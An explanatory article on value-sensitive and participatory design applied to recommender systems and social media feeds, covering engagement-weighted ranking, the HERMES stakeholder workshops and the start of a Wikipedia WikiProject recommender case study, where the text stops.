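# Value-Sensitive and Participatory Design of Recommender Systems and Social Media Feeds

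## Value-sensitive design, participatory design and how ranking algorithms work

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person. Social media feeds are the most familiar kind; others recommend songs, news stories, films or job openings. Nobody can go through everything on a large platform, so the ranking largely determines what people see and which authors, artists and sellers find an audience.

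Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, has two traditions that deal with whose interests a technology should serve. Value-sensitive design is a method for taking account of human values throughout a technical project. Participatory design is an older approach, begun in Scandinavian workplaces, in which the people affected by a technology share decisions about its design. Both developed around things like office software, web browsers and city planning. They are harder to apply to recommender systems, where a value has no effect until someone turns it into a number or a rule.

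### How a feed gets its order

Platforms keep much of their code private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common design from company posts, academic papers, journalism and leaked documents. The system starts with every item it could show. Automated moderation removes items in forbidden categories or flags them for demotion. A fast, rough procedure called candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. A slower model scores these candidates, and the system sorts them by score. The last step, reranking, adjusts the order to improve the list as a whole, for example by avoiding too many posts about the same scandal.

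The score is where most of the argument lies. Machine-learning models trained on past behavior predict how likely the user is to take each of several actions on seeing the item: like it, reply, share it, click through. The trade's word for such actions is engagement. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score(u, i) = Σₐ w(a) × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the item, and the sum runs over the possible actions a. P(a | u, i) is the predicted probability that the user takes action a if the system shows the item, and w(a) is the weight the platform gives that action. "Optimizing for engagement" means ranking mainly by this sum. All large platforms add other terms to it, such as a penalty for items that look like low-quality news.

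The actual weights are sometimes public. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X, formerly Twitter, released the working weights of its "For You" feed on August 13, 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outside reading of the released code, the weighted sum included about sixty predictions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20, and reporting the post −234.

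Suppose a user could see three posts, and take only the weights for likes, replies and copied links. The probabilities below are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(copy link) | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| A political quarrel | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| A guide to filing taxes | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

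With X's weights, the quarrel scores 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.08 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.47 and ranks first, ahead of the tax guide and the photo. Lowering the reply weight to 1, with the same posts, user and predictions, reduces its score to 0.15 and puts it last. The quarrel ranks first when the reply weight is above about 3.1 and last when it is below about 1.7, so an engineer who moves the weight across this range is deciding how prominently the feed should show quarrels, even if nobody describes the decision that way.

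Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not a count of the actions other people have taken. The claim that circulated after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is wrong for this reason. The weights also correct for how common an action is. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large multiplier to have any real effect on the ranking. A weight therefore combines a judgment about what an action is worth with a statistical adjustment, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

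Values enter a ranking algorithm through its weights and, before that, through the choice of signals. If the example also counted reports, and the quarrel had a 0.2 percent chance of drawing one, the penalty of 234 × 0.002 = 0.468 would wipe out almost its entire score, even with the reply weight back at 5. Conversely, an outcome can affect the score only if a model predicts it, so the tax guide gets no credit for leaving the user glad tomorrow to have read it unless something in the system estimates that.

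Companies set the weights in different ways. Thorburn and colleagues describe some platforms that favor one kind of engagement, such as watch time on YouTube, and others that let an algorithm pick whatever weights best raise a single measure, such as user retention. When an algorithm picks the weights, whoever chose the measure has made the value judgment. The weights also change over time. Mick, who follows each release of X's code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gives the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. Mick also reports that X has written labels for posts that fish for replies. Such posts are supposed to lose their points for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the rule was live. If it is, X counts some replies for less than others, which is not possible with a plain weighted sum.

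A post must enter the candidate pool to get a score. The notes to X's code (X, 2026) describe a pool that mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts that a machine-learning model retrieves from elsewhere. After the sum, X applies further rules. In the August code, it multiplied the score of posts from accounts the user didn't follow by 0.75, cut an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5 percent of its score, and could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. That last rule has more to do with what a platform owes its providers, the people whose items it recommends, than with what the viewer would click on. Payment can also change a post's score at this stage. Twitter's 2023 code could double a paying subscriber's score among people who did not follow the account and quadruple it among those who did, according to *What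 Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an analysis from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP).

Companies usually judge whether a new version is better with an A/B test, in which they show two versions to different groups of users and compare measures such as clicks, time spent or purchases. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recommending With, Not For* that users mostly enter the process at this stage, as evaluators of the designers' ideas, and can express only what the designers chose to measure. If the measure is time spent, a reply weight of 5 may well beat a reply weight of 1 among people who would have asked for the calmer feed.

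A ranking system that stopped optimizing for engagement would still need some other objective. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, give the example of news, where a rule against promoting false stories does not determine which true stories to promote. The possible objectives also conflict with each other. Free expression on a platform can make other people feel unsafe. A system that infers a user's illness might offer useful help, but the inference would invade the user's privacy. Some of these conflicts are between the wishes of different people, and those who lose out may not even use the platform.

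### Value-sensitive design

Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s, well before social media feeds were ranked. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as what a person or group considers important in life. Its examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. This very broad definition covers both a taste for tea and a claim to privacy, although only the claim to privacy seems to oblige other people. Friedman, Kahn and Borning keep both in scope but focus mostly on values with ethical import, including privacy, autonomy, informed consent and freedom from bias.

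The method consists of three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology affects and which values are at stake, and defines those values closely enough to study them. The team also considers how to trade them off, and whether a moral value such as privacy should override a preference about looks. In an empirical investigation, the team studies the people involved through interviews, surveys, experiments or records of behavior. It commonly checks whether what people say they value matches what they do, which matters a good deal for systems trained on clicks. In a technical investigation, the team may study how an existing feature helps or hinders a value. For example, blurring a video link between offices protects privacy but makes it harder for colleagues to see who is around. The team may also build something new to support a value it has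 already identified.

The investigations inform one another, so an empirical result can change a concept. In a project on browser cookies, Friedman and others first drew up criteria for informed consent online, such as disclosure, comprehension and a real chance to refuse, and then redesigned a browser to meet them. Testing the redesign revealed a problem the criteria had missed, which was that people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and agree or refuse by rote. The team then added "minimal distraction" to its criteria.

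Value-sensitive design also requires designers to consider both direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. In one study, the Washington group installed large screens in offices to show a live view of a public plaza. The office workers were the direct stakeholders, and the obvious questions were about their health and creativity. But the camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, so the researchers surveyed 750 of those people and interviewed 30 more. More women than men worried about their privacy, which the designers could not have learned from the office workers. Feeds also have indirect stakeholders, such as someone who is ridiculed in a viral post but has never opened the app.

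In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, Borning, Friedman and Kahn admit that the group of stakeholders can grow without limit. Transport policy affects greenhouse gas emissions, so every person on Earth and every future generation has some stake in it. The three researchers take the pragmatic approach of considering how strongly each group is affected and drawing a line at some point.

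*About VSD*, the value-sensitive design tradition's own website, distinguishes the designers' personal values, the values that a technology explicitly supports, and the values of its stakeholders. These are easy to confuse. For example, a designer who loves cycling might build a planning tool that favors bicycle lanes without having decided that it should.

That could have done real damage in UrbanSim, a simulation that projects how a metropolitan region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies, such as a new rail line or a limit on building outside the city. Planners, environmentalists, builders and homeowners disagree bitterly about such choices, and a simulation biased toward one side would be useless to the others.

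In the conceptual investigation, the team identified the direct stakeholders, who were the staff and elected officials of the planning agencies that would use the results, and the indirect ones, who included residents, businesses and neighborhood associations. It then committed the software to the values of fairness (meaning freedom from bias), accountability and support for the democratic process. It classed walkable streets, property rights, room for business expansion and short commutes separately, as stakeholder values. The software was meant to let each group see how a policy would affect what that group cared about, without favoring or ruling out any of these stakeholder values.

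UrbanSim reports its results through indicators, measurable quantities such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year or the share of trips made by car, so the team looked for indicators that matched the different stakeholder values. Walkability was hard to include because simulating trips on foot needs a much finer spatial grid than simulating car traffic. But leaving it out would have biased the software toward drivers, contrary to the commitment to fairness.

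For its empirical work, the team first relied on published research about what people value in cities. It later recruited stakeholders directly, and *Laying the Foundations for Public Participation and Value Advocacy* (Friedman, Borning and colleagues, 2008) describes its work with an environmental group, a county government program and an association of realtors. Each partner could argue for the indicators it thought important on its own pages in the system, which were separate from the neutral technical documentation. All three asked the researchers to write the first draft, and only one then did its own editing, a reminder that participation takes time. Requests from the partners and gaps the team had found itself led to 13 new indicators out of 54, including greenhouse gas emissions.

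The researchers then interviewed twenty Seattle residents, half of whom held postgraduate degrees. Between 15 and 30 percent, depending on the organization, thought it would be acceptable for one organization's pages to be the only information about indicators. Eleven (55 percent) thought the same of the whole system, which showed all the perspectives and the documentation side by side. The study gives some support to the idea that showing rival values together makes a system more acceptable than showing any one of them. But nine people were still unsure or unconvinced, even though the system came out of years of careful work on this problem.

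### Participatory design

Participatory design came out of a conflict over power at work. As computers entered Scandinavian offices and factories in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers joined with trade unions to give workers influence over the machines they would have to use. In the best-known project, Utopia, they worked with graphics unions. Co-determination acts, which gave employees a say in company decisions, supported the researchers' work, and the culture was fairly homogeneous and egalitarian.

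Ekstrand and colleagues name two founding commitments of participatory design. The first is user participation, which means that the people who will use a system help to design it as equals of the professionals. Many of the field's methods serve this end, including workshops, storytelling and rough paper mock-ups that a typesetter can criticize as confidently as an engineer. The second is a concern with the politics of design. Whoever decides how a system works exercises power over the people who must live with it, so a project has to address who holds that power and whether to redistribute it.

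The techniques of participatory design have spread much more widely than its political aims. Software companies now routinely use paper prototypes, but often without the aim of workplace democracy. The participation that remains may look generous but change little about who makes decisions. Ekstrand and colleagues use a distinction between "power to" and "power over". In these terms, a slider for political content gives a user the power to alter the feed, but no power over which sliders exist, their default settings, or what the system does with the user's choice.

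Ekstrand and colleagues set out four levels of participation. In the reply-weight example above, a company using *consultation* might ask users whether their feeds contain too many quarrels and then use the answers however it likes. Under *involvement*, users have more opportunity to contribute to the decision, for example by comparing feeds built with different weights and discussing them with the engineers. Under *participation*, users guide the process and can set its agenda, so they might reject the question about weights and ask why replies count at all. Under *co-production*, they have an equal say over the goals and the outcome, including whether the new ranking goes live.

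People often use "co-design" and "participatory design" interchangeably. On this scale, co-design typically reaches participation, while participatory design in its full form usually reaches co-production because it also addresses the politics of the larger system around the software. Many projects with either label reach neither level. Ekstrand and colleagues cite criticism of recent work on AI systems in which participants attended a single workshop or focus group and gave feedback on something the designers had already made, which is involvement at best.

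### Who has the final say

Value-sensitive design and participatory design both hold that ease of use alone does not make a system good, and UrbanSim's developers openly borrowed from participatory design. The two traditions differ on what should happen when people disagree with the designers.

Value-sensitive design rests, in the words of Borning and colleagues, on "an appeal to the standing of the values at stake". The designers committed UrbanSim to fairness because fairness matters, without putting it to a vote. This protects people who are absent or outnumbered. When the team later ranked requests for new indicators, it declined to go by majority alone, since an issue such as wheelchair access has a moral claim even though it affects few people. But the approach leaves the designers to judge which values have that standing, and it gives nobody the means to enforce the judgment. Borning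 and colleagues note that their commitments met no resistance in a project whose clients were public agencies, but that elsewhere an appeal to values may conflict with economic and political power. In such cases, they hope at most that the method produces better alternatives for citizens' groups and politicians to fight over.

Participatory design gives participants a share in the design decisions. Designers contribute their expertise and argue for what they think best, but they do not have the final say. The weak point is choosing who participates. The tradition began with the workers and managers of single organizations, whom a researcher could find and a union could represent. The readers of a global feed have no union or common employer, and the passer-by on the plaza would not have been included. Later projects have often involved a wider range of people, but a process that shares power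 equally among participants can still be unfair to everyone else. Ekstrand and colleagues, who want designers to share power over recommenders, expect the work to start with small systems because a manageable group cannot easily represent the whole world.

The final say can also go to different parties for different decisions. UrbanSim's developers considered an equal partnership with every stakeholder on every part of the simulation but judged it impractical. Instead, each partner organization had nearly final say over its own pages and less than an equal say over which new indicators the programmers would build. Similarly, a recommender platform might let people set the weights on their own feeds while it decides which candidates to include, which signals to use and how success is measured.

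## Asking stakeholders which values a recommender should serve: the HERMES workshops

Project HERMES tried to find out what the people affected by one e-commerce company's recommender care about. The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), a Slovak research institute, started the two-year project with the unnamed company in July 2024. The researchers applied value-sensitive design through a series of questionnaires and workshops, and produced a checklist of 23 features for a trustworthy recommender.

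### Who took part

Kompan describes the procedure in *Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS*. The researchers listed every group that the partner's recommender might affect and revised the list after a questionnaire and a first workshop. They then sorted the groups into four categories by how strongly the recommender affects what they value and how much influence they have over its design. In a typical online shop, for instance, a sales manager has a lot of influence, while a compulsive shopper is badly affected and has almost none. The researchers gave some categories priority in recruitment so that badly affected groups with little influence would take part.

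Without a step like this, a company tends to hear from the people it already listens to. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), a paper on evaluating recommenders from several stakeholders' points of view, argues that anyone who elicits values should acknowledge that stakeholders have unequal power, and could use theories of deliberative democracy to address it. HERMES considered power when inviting participants, but the company kept some advantages. Its technical team filled in the questionnaire that described the recommender's purpose and stakeholders, and the workshops took place mostly on the company's premises.

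### Where the list of values came from

The HERMES workshops gave participants 31 values to start from, based on a synthesis by Stray and colleagues. They wrote it to give industry, universities and policymakers a common vocabulary for debating recommenders.

Stray and colleagues began by merging four existing compilations into a draft list of values: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large BBC study of its users, a collection of well-being measures and an engineering association's process for ethical design. They then recruited about 40 people from member organizations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose roughly 100 members include companies, universities and civil society groups. According to their 2022 version, each participant first picked a type of recommender, such as a news aggregator, and rated how important each value on the list was for it. Participants then discussed the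 values in small groups at a workshop.

Of the 29 participants who stated their affiliation, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from academia. Almost all were based in the United States. Stray and colleagues expected this bias and added material to offset it, including the feminist ethic of care and African philosophical traditions that emphasize bonds among people. They then merged and edited the entries over several rounds. Eight of the 22 authors worked for Meta, Google, Spotify or Adobe.

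The final list has about thirty values under six headings: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse, safety and societal values. It includes expected values such as privacy, control and fairness, along with less expected ones such as awe, tradition and duty. The authors aimed for entries more specific than "do good" and less specific than a metric. They listed values instead of harms because a list of harms would leave out the good a recommender might do. They state that the list is neither complete nor universal, which matters for a team that applies it in another country and industry.

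### From ratings to a checklist

Every HERMES participant rated each of the 31 values on a five-point scale. The researchers combined the ratings within each stakeholder group and selected that group's ten highest-rated values. They used these to write scenarios for the workshops, putting several values into one situation so that participants would have to face the trade-offs.

A top-ten list is a practical way to plan a three-hour workshop, but it can leave out a value that a few people consider essential. Suppose five people rate accessibility 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, and entertainment 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Entertainment has the higher average, 3.4 against 3.2, although two people consider accessibility essential and nobody considers entertainment essential. If the cutoff falls between the two, the scenarios will be about entertainment. HERMES allowed other values to come up in discussion, but this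 helps only if the two people speak up.

Company representatives, external stakeholders and technical collaborators each had a separate main workshop. Each workshop opened with a short introduction to AI ethics and value-sensitive design, since some participants knew little about either. Afterwards, a researcher went through each recording and noted the participants' positions, the values behind them, the solutions they proposed and the points where they clashed. Others on the team checked the analysis.

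KInIT's *Project HERMES*, the team's own summary, reports that business stakeholders emphasized organizational goals and efficiency, while external stakeholders emphasized users' well-being and effects on society. Developers preferred values they could build into software, such as transparency and accuracy, and often struggled with broader social concerns. Neither KInIT nor Kompan gives the number of participants or the rankings, so it is hard to judge how large these differences were.

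To get from values to software, the team used a hierarchy adapted from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in which values lead to norms, norms to design requirements, and requirements to technical solutions. For example, the value of autonomy could lead to the norm that people should be able to correct a shop's assumptions about them. The requirement would then be an editable user profile, and the solution a settings page where a customer can delete "interested in baby clothes". Each step involves a choice, so another team might go from autonomy to an off switch for personalization. The HERMES checklist includes both options.

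The checklist also includes a "more like this, less like this" function, an incognito mode, explanations of recommendations, a ban on profiling people by sensitive information, and statistics showing whether the system disadvantages some stakeholders. Kompan tried it on the travel site Booking.com and the Slovak bookseller Martinus.sk. Booking.com had six of the 23 features and lacked eight; Martinus had five and lacked eleven. Kompan marked the rest "N/A", noting that some require inside knowledge of the platform. For both sites, these included the most morally important items, which an outsider can't check: the use of sensitive information, paid recommendations that conflict with users' interests, and the statistics on disadvantage.

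Several checklist items also conflict with each other. The checklist says users should be able to select categories such as LGBTQ+-friendly hotels, but a traveler who does so reveals the kind of information that the system must not use for profiling. Two other items connect the recommender or chatbot to "relevant authorities" and stop recommendations once a conversation looks harmful. These measures might protect someone in danger, but with a considerable loss of privacy. The team concluded that designers have to manage such conflicts because they cannot eliminate them, but the checklist has no rule for doing so.

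Kompan calls the checklist validated because stakeholders approved it in the workshops. Their approval is evidence that they found the features acceptable, but neither it nor the two website reviews show whether a recommender with these features would serve their values any better. Implementing the checklist would also require ranking algorithms that pursue several objectives at once. KInIT's researchers found reasons for caution about such algorithms in a case study of five publications, where shared code had spread the same errors through a whole line of research.

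### Scenarios and vetoes

HERMES combined a rating scale with discussion. Value-sensitive design has other techniques that bring out things a rating is likely to miss.

*Value scenarios* are short stories about a technology's future. An ordinary design scenario describes a customer who finds the right product quickly. A value scenario also includes people who never use the system, assumes that the technology has spread widely, and follows its effects over years. For example, a scenario for an online shop might begin with a recommender that infers pregnancy from purchases. Five years later, most shops use it, families share accounts, and a teenager's parents learn of her pregnancy from the shop's front page. A reader who rated privacy 3 out of 5 may rate it higher after reading this. Because designers write the stories, people can react only to futures the designers have thought of. A vivid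 story about an unlikely event could also distort their priorities.

*Value dams and flows* is a way to choose among options when stakeholders disagree. Miller, Friedman and colleagues used it in *Value Tensions in Design* (2007), a study of software for collaboration within a company. Designers drop an option if even a few people strongly oppose it (a dam) and favor an option if many people like it (a flow). The table applies this method to three features of an online shop, using invented survey results.

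| Feature | In favor | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| A "less like this" button | 80% | 1% |
| Recommendations based on past health purchases | 60% | 15% |
| A permanent off switch for personalization | 40% | 2% |

Suppose the designers call something a dam if more than 10 percent of people strongly oppose it, and call anything else with majority support a flow. The button is then a flow, the off switch is neither, and the health recommendations are a dam, although most people want them. If the designers raise the 10 percent threshold to 20 percent, the health recommendations become a flow. So the people who set the thresholds have considerable influence over the results, as engineers do when they set the weight on replies in a feed.

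This method, unlike an average, takes account of how strongly a minority feels, so it can protect people whom a popular feature would harm. But it protects a minority whatever its reasons are. If 15 percent of a travel site's customers strongly objected to a filter for LGBTQ+-friendly hotels, applying the method mechanically would remove the filter. Designers who want to treat the two cases differently need a moral argument beyond the survey results.

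### Users and engineers who agree on the words

For *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), Chen, Piao and colleagues interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners of a large Chinese platform for ordering meals and other local services in April and May 2021. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects. The interviews centered on five values that both groups recognized, but the groups understood nearly all of them differently. This is good reason to doubt that people mean roughly the same thing by a value's name, as ratings, vetoes and checklists all assume.

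| Value | What practitioners emphasized | What users emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation quality | Accuracy, measured by clicks and purchases | Finding something good quickly, and more that is new |
| Privacy | Consent and removal of identifying details | Also what the system infers, and whether companies share data |
| Transparency | A short reason attached to each item | Which data the system uses, and an explanation when something goes wrong |
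| Fairness | Similar exposure for merchants of similar quality, and equally good information for all users | The same price for everyone, and no paid placement |
| Trustworthiness | Vetting merchants and removing fake reviews | Never seeing counterfeit or unhygienic food recommended |

The most instructive misunderstanding was over fairness. Without intervention, an accurate recommender sends most customers to a few popular merchants, so the engineers gave lesser-known ones extra exposure, which they saw as fair. But users couldn't tell why an unfamiliar shop was in their list, and many already suspected the platform of selling places in it. One said that every newly recommended store looked like it was paying a lot of money. The engineers' attempt to make the system fairer could therefore make it look less fair to users. Asking both groups to rate fairness on a five-point scale might not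 have revealed this difference, because everyone might have given it a 5.

To make recommendations more transparent, the engineers attached short reasons to items, such as "delicious and hygienic", and hoped that these would increase trust. But several users hadn't noticed the reasons, and others found them too vague to be useful. This suggests a weakness in the HERMES checklist, where a message like "you might also like ..." satisfies one of the items on explanations. Both Booking.com and Martinus passed that item.

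Practitioners tried to make the platform trustworthy by improving its overall quality, but a user could lose trust after a single bad recommendation. Chen and colleagues compare this to a barrel that holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. An engineer who tracks the average rating of recommended restaurants would not notice this loss of trust.

Interviewers can uncover such differences by asking people what they mean, but interviews are much weaker evidence of what a system does. Users suspected that the platform charged loyal customers more, and one thought that iPhone owners sometimes paid higher prices, but some of these suspicions came from experience with other platforms. The sample was also narrow, since all 20 users were between 20 and 40, seven were students, and no merchants took part, although both sides had opinions about what merchants deserve.

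*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* raises a more basic doubt about interviews by questioning the assumption that values are inner preferences people will report when asked. It applies discursive psychology, which studies what people do with words in conversation, to interviews with designers about the role of values in their work. On this view, an engineer who tells a researcher that privacy is vital is also presenting themselves as a responsible engineer. Chen and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by asking practitioners what they did to support each value and how they measured it.

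### Workshops where people make things

*Generative workshops* are based on the idea that many values are tacit, meaning that they guide what people do but are hard to put into words. Participants therefore make something, such as a collage or a mock-up, and talk about it.

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) used the method with 12 researchers who work with language models. Their procedure would suit a feed equally well. For two weeks before the workshop, participants kept a diary of moments when the model's response didn't fit the situation. In the workshop, they moved from what had happened to why it mattered, and then to the value at stake. Arzberger and colleagues deliberately gave them no list of values. Participants next chose pictures as metaphors for how they would like to work with the model, then sketched controls for it.

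One participant had asked ChatGPT for advice on a study with vulnerable people, and its answer suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis was a flaw in the design. The participant's group decided they wanted a tool that supports careful and responsible work with vulnerable groups. For the metaphor, the participant chose goat herding, because goats mostly go where they should but some wander off and need an expert to step in. The sketch that followed showed an interface that discloses the assumptions behind the model's answers. Other participants decided that the right response to a misaligned system was sometimes not to use it, which a questionnaire about the values a system should serve would not capture.

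Workshop participants often struggled to identify the values behind their experiences and to turn those values into features, and some of their designs remained abstract. The workshops produce detailed material about a few people, which someone still has to interpret.

Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, applied a similar approach to social media. Between March and July 2024 they held seven workshops with 21 people who had professionally or self-diagnosed depression, anxiety or PTSD. They kept the groups to two to four members to make people comfortable talking. In the first activity, participants placed their experiences with feeds on a board according to how often they happened and how they affected their well-being. In the second, they designed an ideal platform with craft supplies or on a shared screen, without input from the researchers.

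Participants mainly complained that they couldn't connect their actions with what the feed showed them next. Milton and colleagues call this entanglement and distinguish six forms of it. In "flattening", for example, the platform treats an action as if it always meant the same thing, so a comment correcting dangerous advice counts as interest in more of it. In "dangling", an action seems to have no effect. One participant blocked a source about seven times and still saw its content. In "overloading", a single action has too large an effect. A participant who liked one psychology quote got a timeline full of inspirational quotes.

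Milton and colleagues attribute this to platforms that combined a social network and a recommender without giving the recommender its own controls. A like used to be a message to a friend and is now also an instruction to an algorithm. In their designs, participants mostly tried to separate these two functions. They added "show more" and "show less" buttons distinct from the like button, a mode in which nothing they did would affect the feed, and separate feeds for different moods, so that mental health content would appear only when they wanted it. Several wanted to label and filter posts with their own tags. They also wanted to write their own reminders to take a break. One found existing reminders patronizing because they came from the platform, while another found similar messages from creators helpful.

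One participant proposed a dislike button, but another worried that it would harm creators' mental health. No creators took part, so this conflict between users and creators came up only because a user happened to think of it.

The workshops are good evidence of how feeds feel to this group, which has much at stake and is rarely asked, but they are less reliable on how feeds work. Some participants believed that platforms count any reaction as approval. That is not true of X, whose released weights penalize reports and "not interested" clicks, although participants used Instagram, YouTube and TikTok most. Nobody built the designs, so it is unknown whether separate feeds or extra buttons would improve well-being. Milton and colleagues warn that a button for every wish would make the interface stressful in a new way.

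### The dispute over lists

Giving people a list of values was controversial long before HERMES. In *Values as Lived Experience*, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche (2009) objected that value-sensitive design classifies values before investigating people's lives. Designers who start with definitions will tend to hear whatever fits those definitions. The researchers wanted to start with fieldwork to learn how values show up locally, and they gave three case studies of how to do it.

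Borning, one of UrbanSim's developers, made a related criticism from inside the tradition. In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design* (2012), Borning and Muller argued that its proponents had claimed too much for universal values. They accepted lists of values as prompts, provided that researchers explain where a list comes from and whose views it reflects. They also asked researchers to let readers hear more from participants and to be open about their own position.

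HERMES is vulnerable to the objection because it relied on the list repeatedly. The researchers based the questionnaire on the list and the scenarios on the questionnaire, then coded the recordings for the values on the list. They identified norms and requirements more openly, from what participants said. But they could record a value missing from the list only if it came up in a scenario written about other values and they could fit it into a coding scheme that had no name for it. Such values do exist. *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender Systems Evaluation Metrics* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, 2025) describes a project on digital archives that held five focus groups of five experts each. One demand it uses as an illustration is "collection equality", which someone compiling values for social media and news is unlikely to think of. Researchers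 could code it as fairness, but that would lose the specific demand, just as a general label would have lost the worry about prices in China.

One reply is that a list reminds people of values they might otherwise forget. The Chinese interviews lend this some support. Chen and colleagues started with values from the literature, had two focus groups revise them, and dropped others, including controllability and autonomy, because interviewees paid them little attention. Yet nearly everything Milton's participants designed centered on control. The difference may be that a bad lunch recommendation matters less than a feed that worsens someone's anxiety. But people may also rarely ask for control over a system when nobody has suggested they could have it. If so, researchers who follow the interviews will leave out a value that people would want on reflection.

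Doing without a list probably does not remove the designers' influence either. Arzberger and colleagues still gave participants a definition of values, examples of values, and a curated set of pictures. Their participants came up with some specific values, such as intellectual humility and the replicability of studies, but also with generic ones such as transparency, consistency and efficiency. The researchers' influence was probably smaller than in HERMES, but it was also harder to see, since a reader can more easily notice what is missing from a list of 31 values than work out how a picture affected participants' answers.

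The objection seems right about the order of the steps but too strong as a case against lists. A team could begin with diaries or open interviews and use the list only afterwards, to check for omissions. None of these studies compared the two orders with the same people, so we can only guess how much difference it would make. HERMES could still have fixed part of the problem with little extra work, by leaving the list out of the coding or by reporting which values participants raised that were not on it.

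### The missing ethical theory

Manders-Huits (2011), in *What Values in Design?*, argued that even perfect elicitation of people's values would not settle what designers ought to do. Inferring what designers ought to do directly from what people value commits what philosophers call the naturalistic fallacy. Manders-Huits also argued that value-sensitive design has no explicit ethical theory for resolving trade-offs, and that designers need to state and justify an ethical starting point.

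The business participants in HERMES emphasized the company's goals, and the external participants emphasized well-being. A five-point scale treats both as preferences of the same kind, so it cannot express the view that a company's wish to sell more should count for less than a customer's wish not to be manipulated, or the view that it should count fully because the company pays for the system. Choosing any rule for combining the ratings settles this question without an argument. Averaging over everyone gives larger groups more weight, while averaging group by group gives the managers as much weight as all of the customers. Dams and flows gives a veto to whoever objects most strongly.

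Defenders of value-sensitive design can reply that it does have moral commitments. As in UrbanSim, designers may give fairness a moral standing that they don't give to a preference for short commutes. Defenders can also argue that people disagree about ethical theories at least as much as about values, so a team that adopted one theory would impose its own views more thoroughly than any list of values does. This second reply is somewhat persuasive against a demand for a complete ethical theory. It is less so against the modest demand that designers give their reasons, because a team that gives no reasons still makes the trade-off between values.

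Stray and colleagues offer a partial answer. They observe that many values on their list, such as privacy, control, transparency and accountability, matter mainly because they serve more basic principles. They cite respect for autonomy, doing good and justice, which are familiar from medical ethics. This would help with some conflicts. If transparency matters because it supports autonomy, designers have little reason to spend time on an explanation that nobody reads. But the basic principles conflict as well. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that a user has an eating disorder, research indicates that dieting videos would harm this person, and the person asks to see them. Respect for autonomy favors showing the videos, while concern for the person's health favors withholding them. Milton's participants wanted tools to block harmful content for themselves,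 which avoids the dilemma for users who recognize the harm, but the platform still has to prioritize one principle for users who don't.

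## Wikipedia: recommending newcomers to volunteer projects

HERMES ended with a checklist, but on Wikipedia researchers followed a similar process through to a working recommender, which volunteers used for six months. It suggested new editors whom the organizers of a volunteer group might invite to join.

WikiProjects are groups of editors who work together on a subject such as medicine, films or military history. A newcomer who joins one can find collaborators, a to-do list and some protection when other editors undo their work. English Wikipedia had about 2,157 WikiProjects at its peak. By July 2017 only 506 were active, meaning that the project's own pages had received more than ten edits in the previous month. Just 12 percent of these active projects had more than ten active members.

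Wikipedia as a whole was also losing newcomers, partly because of automated tools. These tools catch vandalism quickly, but they also undo clumsy edits by well-meaning beginners, many of whom then leave. Halfaker, Geiger and Terveen had already worked with a group of Wikipedians on Snuggle, an interface that helped veterans support newcomers and drew attention to cases where veterans treated them badly. Halfaker, of the Wikimedia Foundation, and Terveen, of the University of Minnesota, then joined Haiyi Zhu and Bowen Yu to build the WikiProject recommender.

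### Value-sensitive design for algorithms

Like most developers of such systems, the team could have used machine learning, training a model on past records to predict a chosen outcome for new editors. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) object in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* that a single prediction target rarely captures everything people care about, and that past records contain past mistakes. For example, a model trained to predict whom organizers invite would learn to pass over the kinds of people they had always passed over.

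Their alternative, which they call value-sensitive algorithm design, has five steps:

1. Find out who the stakeholders are and what they value.
2. Choose algorithms that fit those values, and build prototypes.
3. Work out an acceptable way to run the project with the community.
4. Put the algorithms into use and revise them in response to feedback.
5. Evaluate acceptance, accuracy and impact.

The last step is to evaluate whether stakeholders find the system acceptable given their values, whether it solves the problem it was built for, and how it affects the community. Even an accurate recommender fails if nobody will use it or if it drives people away, though an engineer might regard only accuracy as a property of the algorithm.

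The third step matters more on Wikipedia than on most platforms because its volunteers can resist. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation introduced an image viewer with defects that hid authorship and licensing information. The dispute over who could overrule whom badly damaged trust between editors and developers. By 2017 Wikipedia's policy warned that researchers who disrupt the community can lose their editing privileges. Zhu and colleagues therefore published their plan in advance, invited comments on several forums, and recruited only organizers who signed up.

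### What the organizers wanted

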